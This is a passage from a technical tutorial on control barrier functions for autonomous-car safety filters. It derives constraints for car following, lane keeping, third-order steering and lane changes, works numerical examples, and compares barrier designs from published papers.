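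### Differentiating the pair barrier

Let Δs = s_o − s and Δd = d_o − d, where the subscript o marks the other car. Differentiating the pair barrier twice gives

ḣ = 2Δs Δṡ + 2Δd Δḋ

ḧ = 2Δṡ² + 2Δḋ² + 2Δs (s̈_o − s̈) + 2Δd (d̈_o − d̈)

The controls are inside s̈ and d̈. To find them, differentiate the first two equations of the bicycle model and insert the other two. With κ′ for the rate at which the curvature changes along the road,

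s̈ = [cos ψ / (1 − κd)] a − [v² sin ψ / (L(1 − κd))] tan δ + c_s

d̈ = [sin ψ] a + [v² cos ψ / L] tan δ + c_d

c_s = ṡ (2κḋ + κ′dṡ) / (1 − κd)

c_d = −κ (1 − κd) ṡ²

Both accelerations are linear in a and tan δ, apart from the terms c_s and c_d, which do not depend on the controls. These terms arise because the road curves. On a left-hand bend, a car that drives straight accelerates to the right relative to the road, so c_d is negative.

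Putting everything into the second-order condition and moving the controls to the left gives the form A u ≤ b, here written out as

A_a a + A_δ tan δ ≤ b

A_a = 2 [Δs cos ψ / (1 − κd) + Δd sin ψ]

A_δ = (2v²/L) [Δd cos ψ − Δs sin ψ / (1 − κd)]

b = 2Δṡ² + 2Δḋ² + 2Δs (s̈_o − c_s) + 2Δd (d̈_o − c_d) + (k1 + k2) ḣ + k1 k2 h

At any moment the filter has the current state as input, so A_a, A_δ and b are numbers. The permitted commands form a half-plane in the plane of a and tan δ.

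On a straight road, A_a is twice the distance to the other car measured along the example car's axis. When the other car is in front, A_a is positive and the inequality sets an upper limit on acceleration. When the other car is behind, A_a is negative and the inequality sets a lower limit, so a filter that applies the barrier to a tailgater may make the car speed up. A_δ is proportional to how far the other car lies to the left of that axis, so the inequality limits steering toward whichever side the other car is on. The factor v²/L converts tan δ into sideways acceleration. At 20 m/s it is 143 m/s², so one degree of steering produces 2.5 m/s².

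The rate of change of curvature, κ′, is rarely large enough to matter. Where a freeway straight turns into a bend of 500 m radius over 100 m, κ′ contributes less than 0.01 m/s² for a car travelling at 25 m/s half a metre off the reference line. It can still cause trouble if a map joins a straight directly to an arc, because the curvature then jumps. When a car 1 m to the left of the line drives at 20 m/s from a straight into a left-hand arc of 50 m radius, ṡ jumps by 0.4 m/s although the car's own motion has not changed. If the other car is 20 m ahead, this jump alone lowers h1 by 16 m²/s. The proof assumes that h1 changes continuously, so a designer has to smooth the curvature of the reference line first.

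The terms s̈_o and d̈_o are the other car's acceleration, which the filter can't control and few sensors measure well. The filter needs its value or a bound on it. In *A Barrier-Certified Optimal Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chalaki and Malikopoulos, 2022), cars approaching an intersection share their planned trajectories through a common database, and each car's barrier accounts for how the others will move. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) evaluates the condition for a pair of simulated cars using both cars' commands, which is possible because one program trains all the driving policies together. When neither source of information is available, the filter has to rely on an assumption, and *Beyond Collision Cones* and *SC3BF* assume that other vehicles keep a constant velocity.

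### A car closing on a slower one

Take a straight road, with both cars in the middle of the same lane and pointing along it. The car drives at 20 m/s and the one ahead at a steady 15 m/s. The safety radius is 5 m, slightly more than the 4.85 m at which two example cars could touch, and k1 = k2 = 1 per second. With D for the distance between centres,

h = D² − 25

ḣ = −10D

ḧ = 50 − 2D a

At D = 20 m this gives h = 375, ḣ = −200 and ḧ = 50 − 40a. The condition becomes 50 − 40a − 400 + 375 ≥ 0, so a ≤ 0.625 m/s². At 14 m it becomes 50 − 28a − 280 + 171 ≥ 0, so a ≤ −2.1 m/s².

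| Distance between centres | h | h1 | Highest permitted a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 875 | 575 | +5.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 375 | 175 | +0.6 m/s² |
| 14 m | 171 | 31 | −2.1 m/s² |
| 12 m | 119 | −1 | −3.0 m/s² |

If the driver keeps a constant speed, the ceiling reaches zero at 18.7 m and the filter starts to brake. A car that follows the ceiling from there never brakes harder than 1.3 m/s². The 2.1 m/s² at 14 m applies to a car that is still closing at 5 m/s, for example because the filter has only just detected the vehicle ahead. In the last row h1 is negative, so the proof no longer applies.

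The filter enforces the constraint, but the car ends up following too closely. As h approaches zero, the car's centre settles 5 m behind that of the car ahead, which leaves half a metre between the bumpers at 15 m/s. It can hold that gap only if it immediately matches any braking by the car ahead. The two accelerations have equal weight in this example, so the upper limit on the car's acceleration at 20 m is 0.625 m/s² plus the acceleration of the car ahead. If that car brakes at 3 m/s², the correct limit is −2.4 m/s², but a filter that assumes constant speed still permits acceleration of up to 0.625 m/s².

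A filter could instead always allow for the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². It would then begin to slow the example car at 35 m and, at equal speeds, keep 17.4 m between centres. Allowing for this braking turns a radius of 5 m into something like an ordinary following distance, but it also slows the car behind many cars that never brake.

The squared-distance condition can allow a car that starts with h1 < 0 to accelerate towards an obstacle. Suppose the car is doing 25 m/s when a stationary vehicle appears with its centre 10 m ahead. Then h = 75, ḣ = −500 and ḧ = 1,250 − 20a, so the condition is 325 − 20a ≥ 0, which permits acceleration of up to 16 m/s². The term 2Δṡ² causes this. When one point passes straight through another, the squared distance between them falls to zero and then rises, so it curves upwards, and this curvature helps satisfy the condition even though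 the car is on a collision course. With the unsquared barrier D − 5, the same state and gains require braking at 45 m/s². Neither command prevents the crash, but a filter that uses the squared form should check h1 separately and brake fully when it is negative.

### The quadratic program and its solution

Let a_n and tan δ_n be the nominal command. The filter looks for the permitted command closest to it:

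minimise w_a (a − a_n)² + w_δ (tan δ − tan δ_n)²

subject to A_a a + A_δ tan δ ≤ b

The positive weights w_a and w_δ set how much a change in each control costs. A real filter adds one inequality for each further vehicle and lane edge, plus the limits on the controls, and solves the program numerically. With one inequality and no limits, the solution has a closed form. First calculate by how much the nominal command breaks the inequality, and divide by a measure of how strongly the two controls can act on it:

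m = max(0, A_a a_n + A_δ tan δ_n − b) / (A_a²/w_a + A_δ²/w_δ)

a = a_n − m A_a/w_a

tan δ = tan δ_n − m A_δ/w_δ

If the nominal command satisfies the inequality, m is zero and the command is unchanged. Otherwise, the solution is the point on the edge of the permitted half-plane nearest to the nominal command, with distance determined by the weights.

The weights strongly affect how much the filter brakes and how much it steers. If the car ahead is again 14 m away, but 1 m to the left, the condition becomes 28a + 286 tan δ ≤ −58. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* simulates a car at up to 10 m/s with weights of 0.15 for the acceleration and 1 for tan δ. At 20 m/s, these weights would make the filter turn the wheels 11 degrees to the right and hardly brake, which implies a sideways acceleration of 27 m/s², far more than any road car can manage. If the designer weights sideways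 and lengthwise acceleration equally, the filter brakes at 2.1 m/s² and steers by less than a tenth of a degree. The proof covers both commands because the bicycle model does not limit tire grip.

When the car is directly behind the other and points straight at it, Δd and ψ are both zero, and so is A_δ. The closed form then leaves the steering at its nominal value and reduces the acceleration to b/A_a. The filter brakes and never swerves, whatever the weights and even if the next lane is empty. By symmetry, a small turn to either side has the same small effect on the squared distance, so the inequality favors neither direction.

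The same thing happens in simulations with any barrier that treats left and right alike. In *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions*, the car steers round a circular obstacle with a 4 m radius whose centre is 10 cm to the right of the line the car follows. Because of this offset, the car passes on the left. If the obstacle were centred on the line, the steering coefficient would be zero and the car would stop in front of the obstacle.

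A planner or a driver can break the tie by starting to steer, which makes A_δ nonzero. The filter can also fail to brake when braking would help. If the two cars are exactly side by side, A_a is zero and only steering affects the constraint. Both coefficients are zero only if the two reference points coincide or the car is standing still next to the other one.

### When steering appears too early

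The derivation depends on using the rear axle as the reference point. If the centre of mass is used instead, a straight road gives ṡ = v cos(ψ + β) and ḋ = v sin(ψ + β), where the slip angle β depends on the steering angle δ. Steering then appears in the first derivative of the pair barrier, inside a sine and a cosine, while acceleration appears only in the second. As a result, the condition is not linear in the controls, and the two controls have different relative degrees.

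One remedy is to treat β as small and use it as the control, with cos β ≈ 1 and sin β ≈ β. For the example car, with its centre of mass midway between the axles, tan δ = 0.3 gives a slip angle of 8.5 degrees, and the approximation overstates the speed along the car's axis by about 1 per cent. *SC3BF* allows slip angles up to 0.28 radians (16 degrees), where the error is 4 per cent. The approximation makes the model linear in the controls, but steering still appears in ḣ, while acceleration first appears in ḧ. *Beyond Collision Cones* cites this mismatch as a reason not to use the higher-order condition with such models.

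The other remedy is to make the steering rate the control and add the steering angle to the state. Differentiating sin(ψ + β) once more then produces a term linear in the steering rate, alongside the acceleration term. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* does this, as do Xu and Alrifaee. The model needs no small-angle approximation, but the limit on the steering angle becomes a limit on the state, so a filter that must respect it needs additional barriers.

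*Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) also treats the steering angle as part of the state in road coordinates. It steps the bicycle model forward numerically and linearizes the result at every planner update. This method works for almost any model, but the resulting limit is exact only at the state and command used for the linearization.

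The choice of controls can also push steering to a higher derivative. Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs*, study a vehicle controlled by a driving force and an angular acceleration. The force first appears in the second derivative of the distance barrier, and the angular acceleration in the third. A filter that stops at the second derivative can only brake, which they consider right for following a car but wrong for overtaking one. The third derivative includes both controls, but also the rate of change of the force. They therefore make the force part of the state and let the filter choose its rate, which requires two more barriers to keep the force within its limits. When the controls are limited, they find that the program is solvable far more often if the condition includes every control.

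### Barriers that already contain the velocity

If the barrier depends on speed and heading, the controls appear in its first derivative. A time-gap barrier has this property in car following. Its first derivative contains the speed of the car ahead but not its acceleration, which is an advantage over the second-order condition. Chalaki and Malikopoulos use a time gap with a constant distance added, and they let either car go first at a crossing. If car i crosses before car j, the required gap depends on the speed of car j, so the acceleration of car i is missing from the first derivative. A second derivative would bring it in, together with the rate of change of car j's acceleration. A time gap also accounts only for braking, a drawback that *SC3BF* points out for the related barriers based on braking distance. Those barriers reject states from which the car could pass safely by steering.

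The collision cone uses the direction of the relative velocity. If both vehicles keep their velocities, they come closer than r only if the relative velocity points into a cone whose sides touch the safety circle. With w for the relative speed and h for the pair barrier, the cone barrier on a straight road is

h_cone = ½ ḣ + w √h

This has the structure of h1, with 2w√h in place of k1 h. Since it contains the velocity, its first derivative contains both acceleration and steering, and one gain is enough. The square root has infinite slope at h = 0, so the formula for the derivative breaks down at contact, where a safety filter should be most reliable.

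The cone also does not account for the car's closing speed or distance. When the example car is directly behind a slower one, h_cone = w(√(D² − r²) − D), which is negative at every distance. At 5 m/s closing speed it is −3.2 at 20 m and −0.3 at 200 m. Ordinary freeway driving, where cars often catch up with slower ones, is thus mostly outside the safe set. *Beyond Collision Cones* describes how this can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Among many obstacles, the cones together may cover every direction even when there is plenty of free space.

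Its own proposal is a parabola. Let v∥ be the rate at which the distance changes (negative when closing) and v⊥ the sideways part of the relative velocity. Then

h_par = v∥ + k_λ (√h / w) v⊥² + k_μ √h

Directly behind another car, the middle term is zero and the barrier allows closing speeds up to k_μ √h. With k_μ = 0.5 per second, the example car may close at 9.7 m/s from 20 m away. For the small-slip bicycle model with limited acceleration and steering, the paper proves that at every point on the boundary of the safe set, some permitted command satisfies the condition. The proof assumes that the car always keeps above a minimum speed and stays at least s times the safety radius away, with s > 1. *SC3BF* objects that the controller enforces neither assumption. For example, h_par ≥ 0 does not keep the car at the larger distance.

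*SC3BF* instead moves the tip of the cone, so that the car may approach at a rate that grows with the distance and with the square of its own speed. It treats the two sides of the cone as separate barriers and enforces the one on the side toward which the relative velocity leans. If the velocity leans to neither side, the filter picks one by a fixed rule. As a result, the steering coefficient does not vanish directly behind another car, whereas it does with the plain cone, the parabola and the second-order condition. At contact, the filter switches to two simpler limits that stop the distance from shrinking and the closing speed from growing. If the allowed approach rate is small enough, the filter always has a solution, and the paper proves that the safe set is forward invariant. The proof assumes that the obstacles hold a constant velocity and have a known top speed.

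The same paper compares these barriers on a simulated robot with a 0.3 m radius and a top speed of 3.5 m/s that must cross a field of moving discs. Each method ran on the same 100 random fields for each number of obstacles, with the gain that suited it best. "Intervention" is the average distance between the nominal and filtered commands in successful runs, relative to the control limits.

| Barrier | Success, 20 obstacles | Success, 50 | Success, 100 | Intervention, 20 obstacles |
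|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% | 0.470 |
| Collision cone, one side at a time (mixed-integer program) | 53% | 38% | 12% | 0.119 |
| Parabola | 84% | 48% | 17% | 0.357 |
| Shifted cone (better of two settings) | 92% | 67% | 27% | 0.053 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column of success rates, and the plain cone is clearly too strict for crowded spaces. But the obstacles do not react to the robot, and a run counts as a failure if the optimization program has no solution, even without a collision. The success rates therefore measure how often a method gets through, and only partly how safe it is. Cars in lanes also meet a much narrower range of directions than this robot does. The comparison leaves out the second-order condition.

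Activated backstepping starts from an imaginary vehicle that can choose its velocity directly. For such a vehicle the plain distance barrier has relative degree one, and an ordinary first-order filter yields a safe velocity at every position. The method then compares the real car with this model. Let σ be ḣ at the car's actual velocity minus ḣ at the safe one. The barrier is

h_act = h − max(0, −σ)² / (2μ)

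with a positive constant μ. If the distance is growing faster, or shrinking more slowly, than with the safe velocity, σ is positive and the barrier is simply h. Otherwise the barrier subtracts a penalty, and because the penalty depends on the velocity, its derivative contains the controls. Standard backstepping penalises every deviation from the safe velocity, including harmless ones, so it leaves a smaller safe set.

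The paper's pendulum example, in which a motor must keep a pendulum above the horizontal, best shows the advantage of activated backstepping over the higher-order condition. The higher-order condition cannot constrain the torque as the pendulum passes the upright position, because the torque's coefficient is zero there. At high speed, the required torque grows without limit just before that point. Activated backstepping avoids this, and its commands do not chatter, though they change somewhat more sharply than those of standard backstepping. It requires a second controller, which the designer must construct and differentiate, and another constant to tune. The proof also assumes that the car is moving and that its acceleration and steering are unlimited, and the simulated obstacle is stationary. If the obstacle were a moving car, the derivative of the penalty would contain that car's acceleration,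 as do the derivatives of the cone and the parabola.

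## Lane boundaries as higher-order barriers

The second-order condition for the distance between two cars also works for lane lines. The algebra is shorter, because a line has a fixed value of d and does not accelerate. The example car has c = 0.85 m to spare on each side, so its two barriers are

h = c + d for the right-hand line

h = c − d for the left-hand line

Both have relative degree two, so the condition needs the same sideways acceleration as the pair barrier, here with ṡ written out:

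d̈ = a sin ψ + (v²/L) cos ψ tan δ − κv² cos² ψ / (1 − κd)

The last term is the sideways acceleration the car needs just to follow the bend. At 20 m/s on a left-hand bend of 200 m radius, it is 2 m/s².

For the two lines, the second-order condition becomes

d̈ ≥ −(k1 + k2) ḋ − k1 k2 (c + d)

d̈ ≤ −(k1 + k2) ḋ + k1 k2 (c − d)

With the expression for d̈ inserted, these are two linear limits on a and tan δ, which the filter adds to its quadratic program.

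Suppose the car is in the middle of the lane when the 200 m bend begins, and the driver holds the wheel straight. With both gains at 2 per second, the filter starts to steer after 0.16 seconds, when the car has drifted less than 3 cm. Without the filter, the car would touch the line after 0.9 seconds.

The filter needs the correct curvature for this. If it treats the road as straight, its value of d̈ is off by 2 m/s², and it guarantees only that ḧ + 4ḣ + 4h is at least −2. The car can then settle at h = −0.5 m, half a metre over the line. In general the overshoot is the error in d̈ divided by k1 k2, so higher gains reduce it. *Control Barrier Functions for Linear Continuous-Time Input-Delay Systems with Limited-Horizon Previewable Disturbances* (2024) treats curvature as a disturbance known only a limited time ahead. Its lane-keeping example lets the car move up to 0.6 m from the centre and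 compares three steering limits.

### A car drifting towards the line

For example, a car is driving at 20 m/s on a straight road, 0.6 m to the right of the lane centre and pointing 0.02 radians (1.1 degrees) to the right. It has h = 0.25 m left and drifts right at 0.4 m/s, so it will touch the right-hand line in about 0.6 seconds.

With both gains at 1 per second, h1 = ḣ + k1 h = −0.4 + 0.25 = −0.15, so the car starts outside the set that the proof covers, although it is inside its lane. The condition still requires d̈ ≥ 0.55 m/s², but a car that follows it exactly crosses the line after 1.7 seconds and goes about a centimetre over.

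With both gains at 2 per second, h1 = −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the guarantee holds. The condition for the right-hand line becomes

d̈ ≥ 4 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.6 m/s²

At 20 m/s this takes tan δ = 0.0042, or 0.24 degrees of steering to the left. The constraint for the left-hand line allows any lateral acceleration up to 7.4 m/s². If the nominal controller keeps steering to the right, the filter lets the car approach the right-hand line more and more slowly and then drive along it. The nominal controller must bring the car back to the middle of the lane.

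The value c = 0.85 m assumes that the body is parallel to the road. If the example car extends 0.85 m beyond each axle, its front corners are 3.65 m ahead of the reference point, and at 0.02 radians the right one is 7 cm closer to the line than the barrier assumes. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, reduce the room by an offset that depends on the heading,

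l_f |sin ψ| + (W/2) |cos ψ|

where W is the car's width and l_f the distance from the centre of gravity to the front axle. This covers the body only as far as the axle, so a designer would lengthen l_f to reach the bumper. Other designs account for the corners with an elliptical lane barrier, or describe the road edge as a chain of straight segments.

### Why the two edges do not conflict

A filter that enforces two limits at once can run into a state where no command satisfies both. Here the right-hand line sets a lower limit on d̈ and the left-hand line an upper one. Subtracting one from the other cancels ḋ and d, and leaves an interval of width

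2c k1 k2

With both gains at 2 per second, the width is 1.7 × 4 = 6.8 m/s², and the interval in the example runs from 0.6 to 7.4 m/s². The width does not depend on position, speed, heading or curvature.

Kim, Diagne and Krstić (2025), in *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries*, prove a general version of this. They call two barriers parallel if their sum is constant, as (c + d) + (c − d) = 2c is. If both barriers use the same linear gain at each step, the derived functions h1 also have a constant sum, and so on up to the derivative that contains the controls. The program with the two limits then has a closed-form solution. They also choose the first gain from the initial state, so that both h1 functions start positive. For the lane this means

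k1 > max( −ḋ/(c + d), ḋ/(c − d) )

evaluated at the start. The drifting car needs k1 above 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 per second, which is why 2 works and 1 does not.

The barriers for the two lane lines must use the same gains. Suppose a designer uses 1 per second for the right-hand line and 4 per second for the left, and the car is in the middle of the lane, drifting left at 3 m/s. Both h1 functions are positive, but the left-hand barrier requires d̈ ≤ −10.4 m/s² and the right-hand barrier requires d̈ ≥ −6.9 m/s², so no command satisfies both.

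The result also requires the lines to stay the same distance apart. Where a 3.5 m lane tapers to nothing over 100 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s loses 0.7 m of lane width every second. With both gains at 2, the interval closes when the lane is still 2.5 m wide, 0.7 m wider than the car.

It is tempting to use a single barrier for both lines, h = c² − d², which is positive exactly when the car is in its lane. Its gradient vanishes in the middle of the lane, though, and steering then has no effect on the condition. At d = 0 the second-order condition reduces to

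ḋ² ≤ k1 k2 c² / 2

With both gains at 2, a car that crosses the middle of its lane at more than 1.2 m/s violates this condition, and no steering command can change that, even though the car is as far as possible from both lines. Kim and colleagues simulated both designs on a simple vehicle that started on the midline of a winding corridor. With the single barrier, the commands grew without bound when the vehicle returned to the midline after 2.2 seconds, while the pair of barriers kept it in the corridor.

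Their proof assumes unlimited controls, so although the interval of width 2c k1 k2 always exists, the car may be unable to reach it. With equal gains k, the hardest case within the guaranteed set is a car at one line that drifts towards the other at the highest permitted speed, 2ck. The condition then requires a sideways acceleration of 2ck² to slow the drift. For k = 2 that is 6.8 m/s², more than a wet road provides. Keeping the acceleration below 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) on a straight road limits the gains to 1.3 per second. On the 200 m bend at 20 m/s, following the road already uses 2 m/s², so the limit drops to 0.7 per second. Both limits exclude the drifting car of the example, which needs gains above 1.6. The designer therefore has to choose between a larger guaranteed set and one in which the car can always meet the condition.

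### Steering that takes time

The front wheels cannot jump to a new angle. If the filter commands the steering rate instead of the angle, the control first appears in the third derivative of d, and the condition needs a third gain. With all three gains equal to λ, and h‴ for the third derivative in time, it reads

h‴ + 3λ ḧ + 3λ² ḣ + λ³ h ≥ 0

The proof applies the exponential argument a third time and requires three functions to be non-negative at the start: h, h1 = ḣ + λh, and h2 = ḧ + 2λḣ + λ²h. Because h2 contains ḧ, the current steering angle now affects whether a state is in the guaranteed set.

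If the wheels of the drifting car point straight ahead, then ḧ = 0 and h2 = −0.8λ + 0.25λ², which is non-negative only if λ is at least 3.2 per second. That is twice the gain that the second-order condition requires, because the car keeps drifting while the wheels turn. At λ = 3.2 the condition requires a steering rate of 1.6 degrees per second, which is within any car's steering capability.

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023), in *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, use this third-order condition for the edges of a race track, with λ = 2.5. One neural network learns to drive from camera images, and a second estimates the car's offset, heading and the curvature of the track for the filter. Their control is the steering angle rather than its rate, but they still need the third derivative because, in their tyre model, steering changes the turning acceleration,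 which changes the turning rate, which changes the heading. The model's equation for sideways velocity leaves out the sideways force from the turned front tyres. The tyre model of Ames and colleagues includes that force, so the steering angle appears in the second derivative. For a one-tenth-scale car, Kalaria and colleagues used the kinematic model, which needs only two derivatives.

Their filter requires the condition to hold with 95 per cent confidence, given the uncertainty of the estimates. It is also allowed to violate the condition at a penalty, so the track edges are soft constraints and the proof does not apply. The filter still sped up learning. In the Carla driving simulator, the network first completed a lap along the racing line, which runs close to the edges, in training round 6 with the filter and round 10 without it.

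In both the second-order and the third-order condition, the effect of steering is proportional to v²/L and disappears as the car slows to a stop. Suppose a car is moving at 1 m/s, 10 cm from the right-hand line and pointing 10 degrees towards it. With both gains at 2 per second, the second-order condition requires d̈ ≥ 0.3 m/s², which would take 40 degrees of steering. Braking at 1.7 m/s² also meets this requirement, because a sin ψ is not negligible at this angle. Kim and colleagues show for a similar model that both controls lose their effect only when the vehicle is stationary and points along the edge. There, h does not change and the condition holds without any command.

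### Subtracting the lateral stopping distance

In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues use a lane barrier with the stopping distance already built in. A car that drifts sideways at ḋ and can accelerate the other way at up to A comes to rest, relative to the lane, after a further ḋ²/(2A). Their barrier subtracts that distance from the room that remains on the side towards which the car is drifting:

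h = c − sgn(ḋ) d − ḋ²/(2A)

Here sgn(ḋ) is +1 for a drift to the left and −1 for a drift to the right. Since h contains ḋ, its first derivative contains d̈ and with it the steering angle:

ḣ = −|ḋ| − ḋ d̈/A

If the car accelerates against its drift at exactly A, then ḣ = 0. A permitted command therefore always satisfies the condition, and h is a control barrier function even with the limit on sideways acceleration. With ḣ ≥ −k h, the lower limit for a car drifting to the right is

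d̈ ≥ A (1 − k h/|ḋ|)

which never exceeds A as long as h is non-negative.

The value of h can be non-negative even when the car is outside its lane. If the car is beyond the left-hand line and drifting back, the formula measures the room on the right, so h is positive. The proof therefore covers the states that satisfy both h > 0 and |d| ≤ c. From these states the car cannot leave the lane, because at either line it can only be moving inwards. The sign function also makes h jump when the drift reverses. At d = −0.6 m, h falls from 1.45 m to 0.25 m when a slow drift to the left turns into one to the right. The jump is harmless because both values are non-negative anywhere in the lane.

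The barrier restricts only the sideways position and speed, so it does not directly prevent the car from spinning within its lane. Ames and colleagues rule this out for their tyre model by showing that the heading and turning rate are bounded whenever the sideways speed, sideways acceleration and curvature are bounded. The proof assumes constant forward speed and tyre forces proportional to slip.

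They simulate a 1,650 kg car at 27.7 m/s (100 km/h) on a curved road, with 0.9 m of room on each side and A = 0.3 g. The nominal controller steers by looking about 0.7 seconds ahead, and the car stays within both limits. But d̈ is the acceleration relative to the lane, and the tyres must also provide the acceleration needed to follow the bend. At that speed, a bend of 500 m radius requires an extra 1.5 m/s², so the tyres may have to provide 0.46 g even when d̈ stays within 0.3 g. A designer who wants to limit tyre force must subtract the curvature term from A.

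For the car that drifts at 0.4 m/s, with gains of 2 in both designs and A = 0.3 g, the second-order filter starts to steer 0.40 m from the line and the stopping-distance filter at 0.23 m. The later start means a stronger correction, with a peak sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.3 m/s². The larger difference is in how fast a drift each design accepts:

| | Second-order, gains 1.3 | Second-order, gains 2 | Stopping distance, A = 0.3 g |
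|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted drift, 0.10 m from the line | 0.13 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| Fastest permitted drift, 0.25 m from the line | 0.33 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Fastest permitted drift, 0.85 m from the line | 1.1 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Highest sideways acceleration required, straight road | 2.9 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

With the same acceleration limit A, the stopping-distance barrier allows a drift several times as fast close to the line, because it relies on the filter using all of A if necessary. This helps when the car has to recover from a gust or a late command, since the state is more likely to be inside the guaranteed set. It is a drawback if the tyres provide less than A or the steering needs time to build it up. The second-order design has no explicit acceleration limit, so the designer has to work one out from the gains. However, its formula has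 no sign function and accounts for variable speed.

Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues (2020), in *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, adapt the stopping-distance barrier to a computer that holds each steering command for a fixed time step. The stopping distance grows by half the distance the car drifts in one step, or 1 cm at a drift speed of 0.4 m/s and 20 updates a second. The safe set approaches that of Ames and colleagues as the step shrinks. The condition at the next step depends on the direction the car will then be drifting, which depends on the command. The filter must therefore solve a mixed-integer program, which has yes-or-no variables as well as continuous ones and is harder to solve than an ordinary quadratic program.

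In simulation at 8.3 m/s, starting 0.5 m off centre, both versions kept the car within 0.9 m of the centre and its acceleration within 0.3 g. When the road began to bend, the car with the continuous-time filter drifted up to 0.4 m from the centre. The other stayed much closer but accelerated less smoothly. Neither came near the line on the bend, so the test compares ride and tracking rather than safety.

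The yes-or-no variables can also give the filter a way to steer the car past an obstacle on either side, which a barrier that treats left and right alike does not provide. Cavorsi and colleagues model the obstacle as a point where the lane splits in two, and require the car to stay in at least one branch. In their simulations, the car tended to go in whichever direction it was already accelerating.

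### Lane changes

A filter that always enforces both lane lines would make lane changes impossible, so a designer has to decide which constraint to relax, and when. The simplest option is to have no hard lane constraint. *Rule-Based Safety-Critical Control Design using Control Barrier Functions* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses soft constraints that pull the car's offset and heading towards the centre line of the current or target lane. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (2026) uses soft constraints of the same kind. The hard constraints in the 2021 controller apply only to other cars. During a lane change, the car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead in its own lane and from the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. This distance is 1.5 seconds of travel at the following vehicle's speed, plus a braking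 distance if the follower is faster. If all the vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the car needs about 65 m of free road in the target lane, including its own length.

Once the car is fully in the target lane, the controller drops the constraints for the old leader and for the car behind. If the program has no solution during the manoeuvre, the controller returns to the old lane and reduces the required distances to the cars in the target lane to a braking distance, or to a sideways gap if the cars are side by side. He and colleagues require the state to lie in both the old and the new safe set at the moment of any such switch, because otherwise the new barrier starts out negative.

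They tested the controller in 5,000 random one-minute simulations for each of two road types, with six other vehicles.

| Outcome | City | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change completed | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Still in the original lane after 60 s | 37.1% | 44.2% |
| Program without a solution | 0.5% | 0.2% |

They attribute the runs without a solution to other simulated cars driving through one another, so that a different car is suddenly the one ahead in the target lane. In the tests, the controller has exact data about every car, and the other cars do not react to the car it controls.

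Enforcing the lane line as a hard constraint can force an emergency swerve after an aborted lane change. Suppose the example car is straddling the left-hand line at d = 1.75 m and moving left at 1 m/s when the planner calls off the manoeuvre. If the filter restores the left-hand barrier at once, h is −0.9 m, and with gains of 2 the condition requires d̈ ≤ −7.6 m/s². A soft constraint lets the car return gradually, but nothing in He and colleagues' controller keeps the car from leaving the road.

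*Agile Decision-Making and Safety-Critical Motion Planning for Emergency Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses separate constraints for the edges of the road and for lane keeping. The outermost road boundaries apply at all times. During lane keeping, the planner also penalises the car for leaving a narrow band around the centre line. It removes this band for lane changes. For the example car moving one lane to the left, the permanent limits would be d ≥ −0.85 m and d ≤ 4.35 m. The barriers for these limits also have a constant sum, now 5.2 m, so they do not conflict either. The filter can switch to the two lines of the new lane once the whole car is inside it, at d = 2.65 m, if the car is not drifting too fast towards the far line.

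Squires and colleagues make the decision depend on the gaps to other cars, without a separate lane-change mode. For each line they simulate a fallback manoeuvre, in which the car brakes and straightens up, and take the smallest distance to the line along the way as the value of the barrier. Like the stopping distance, this measures how close the car would get if it did its best to avoid the line. It needs no derivatives, and it works with models that are not control-affine. In the cases they computed, the simulation took at most 33 time steps. Their combined barrier always enforces the outer road edges and the speed limit. In addition, at least one of the following must hold:

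- The car stays in the first lane, at a safe distance from the leader there.
- The car stays in the second lane, at a safe distance from the leader there.
- The car is at a safe distance from both leaders and may cross the line between the lanes.

The barrier does not account for cars approaching from behind in the target lane and assumes that the leaders never turn. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) presents a method that checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane before a lane change may start, and bases the rear gap on the speed of the vehicle behind.

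Frauenfelder, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Decentralized Vehicle Coordination and Lane Switching without Switching of Controllers*, avoid switching altogether by letting the line move. Their barrier for the left-hand side is

h = y_max + wλ − y

where y is the car's sideways position, y_max the position of the line, w the lane width and λ a number that grows from 0 to about 1 with the gap to a neighbour in the left lane. There is one such barrier for the neighbour ahead and one for the neighbour behind. When the gap reaches 90 per cent of the safe following distance, λ is 0.5 and the car may move to the middle of the next lane. A second function works the other way round: the closer the car gets to the left-hand lane, the more distance it must keep from the vehicle ahead there. The car thus moves to the line, drops back until the gap is large enough, and crosses. Every car runs the same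 controller, so a neighbour behind sees the car at the line and makes room.

The barriers limit the position of a reference point, so an example car at the line already has half its body in the next lane, whether or not a neighbour is beside it. Avoiding contact then depends on the neighbour following the same rules. The model also lets the filter set the speed directly, as if a car could change speed instantly. In addition, λ rises steeply at the end. With the paper's following time of 0.9 seconds, the safe distance at 20 m/s is 18 m, and the line moves by half a lane over the last 1.8 m. If an uncooperative neighbour closes that last 1.8 m at 5 m/s, the line moves back 1.75 m in 0.36 seconds, faster than the example car can move sideways.

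## When brakes and tyres cannot meet the condition

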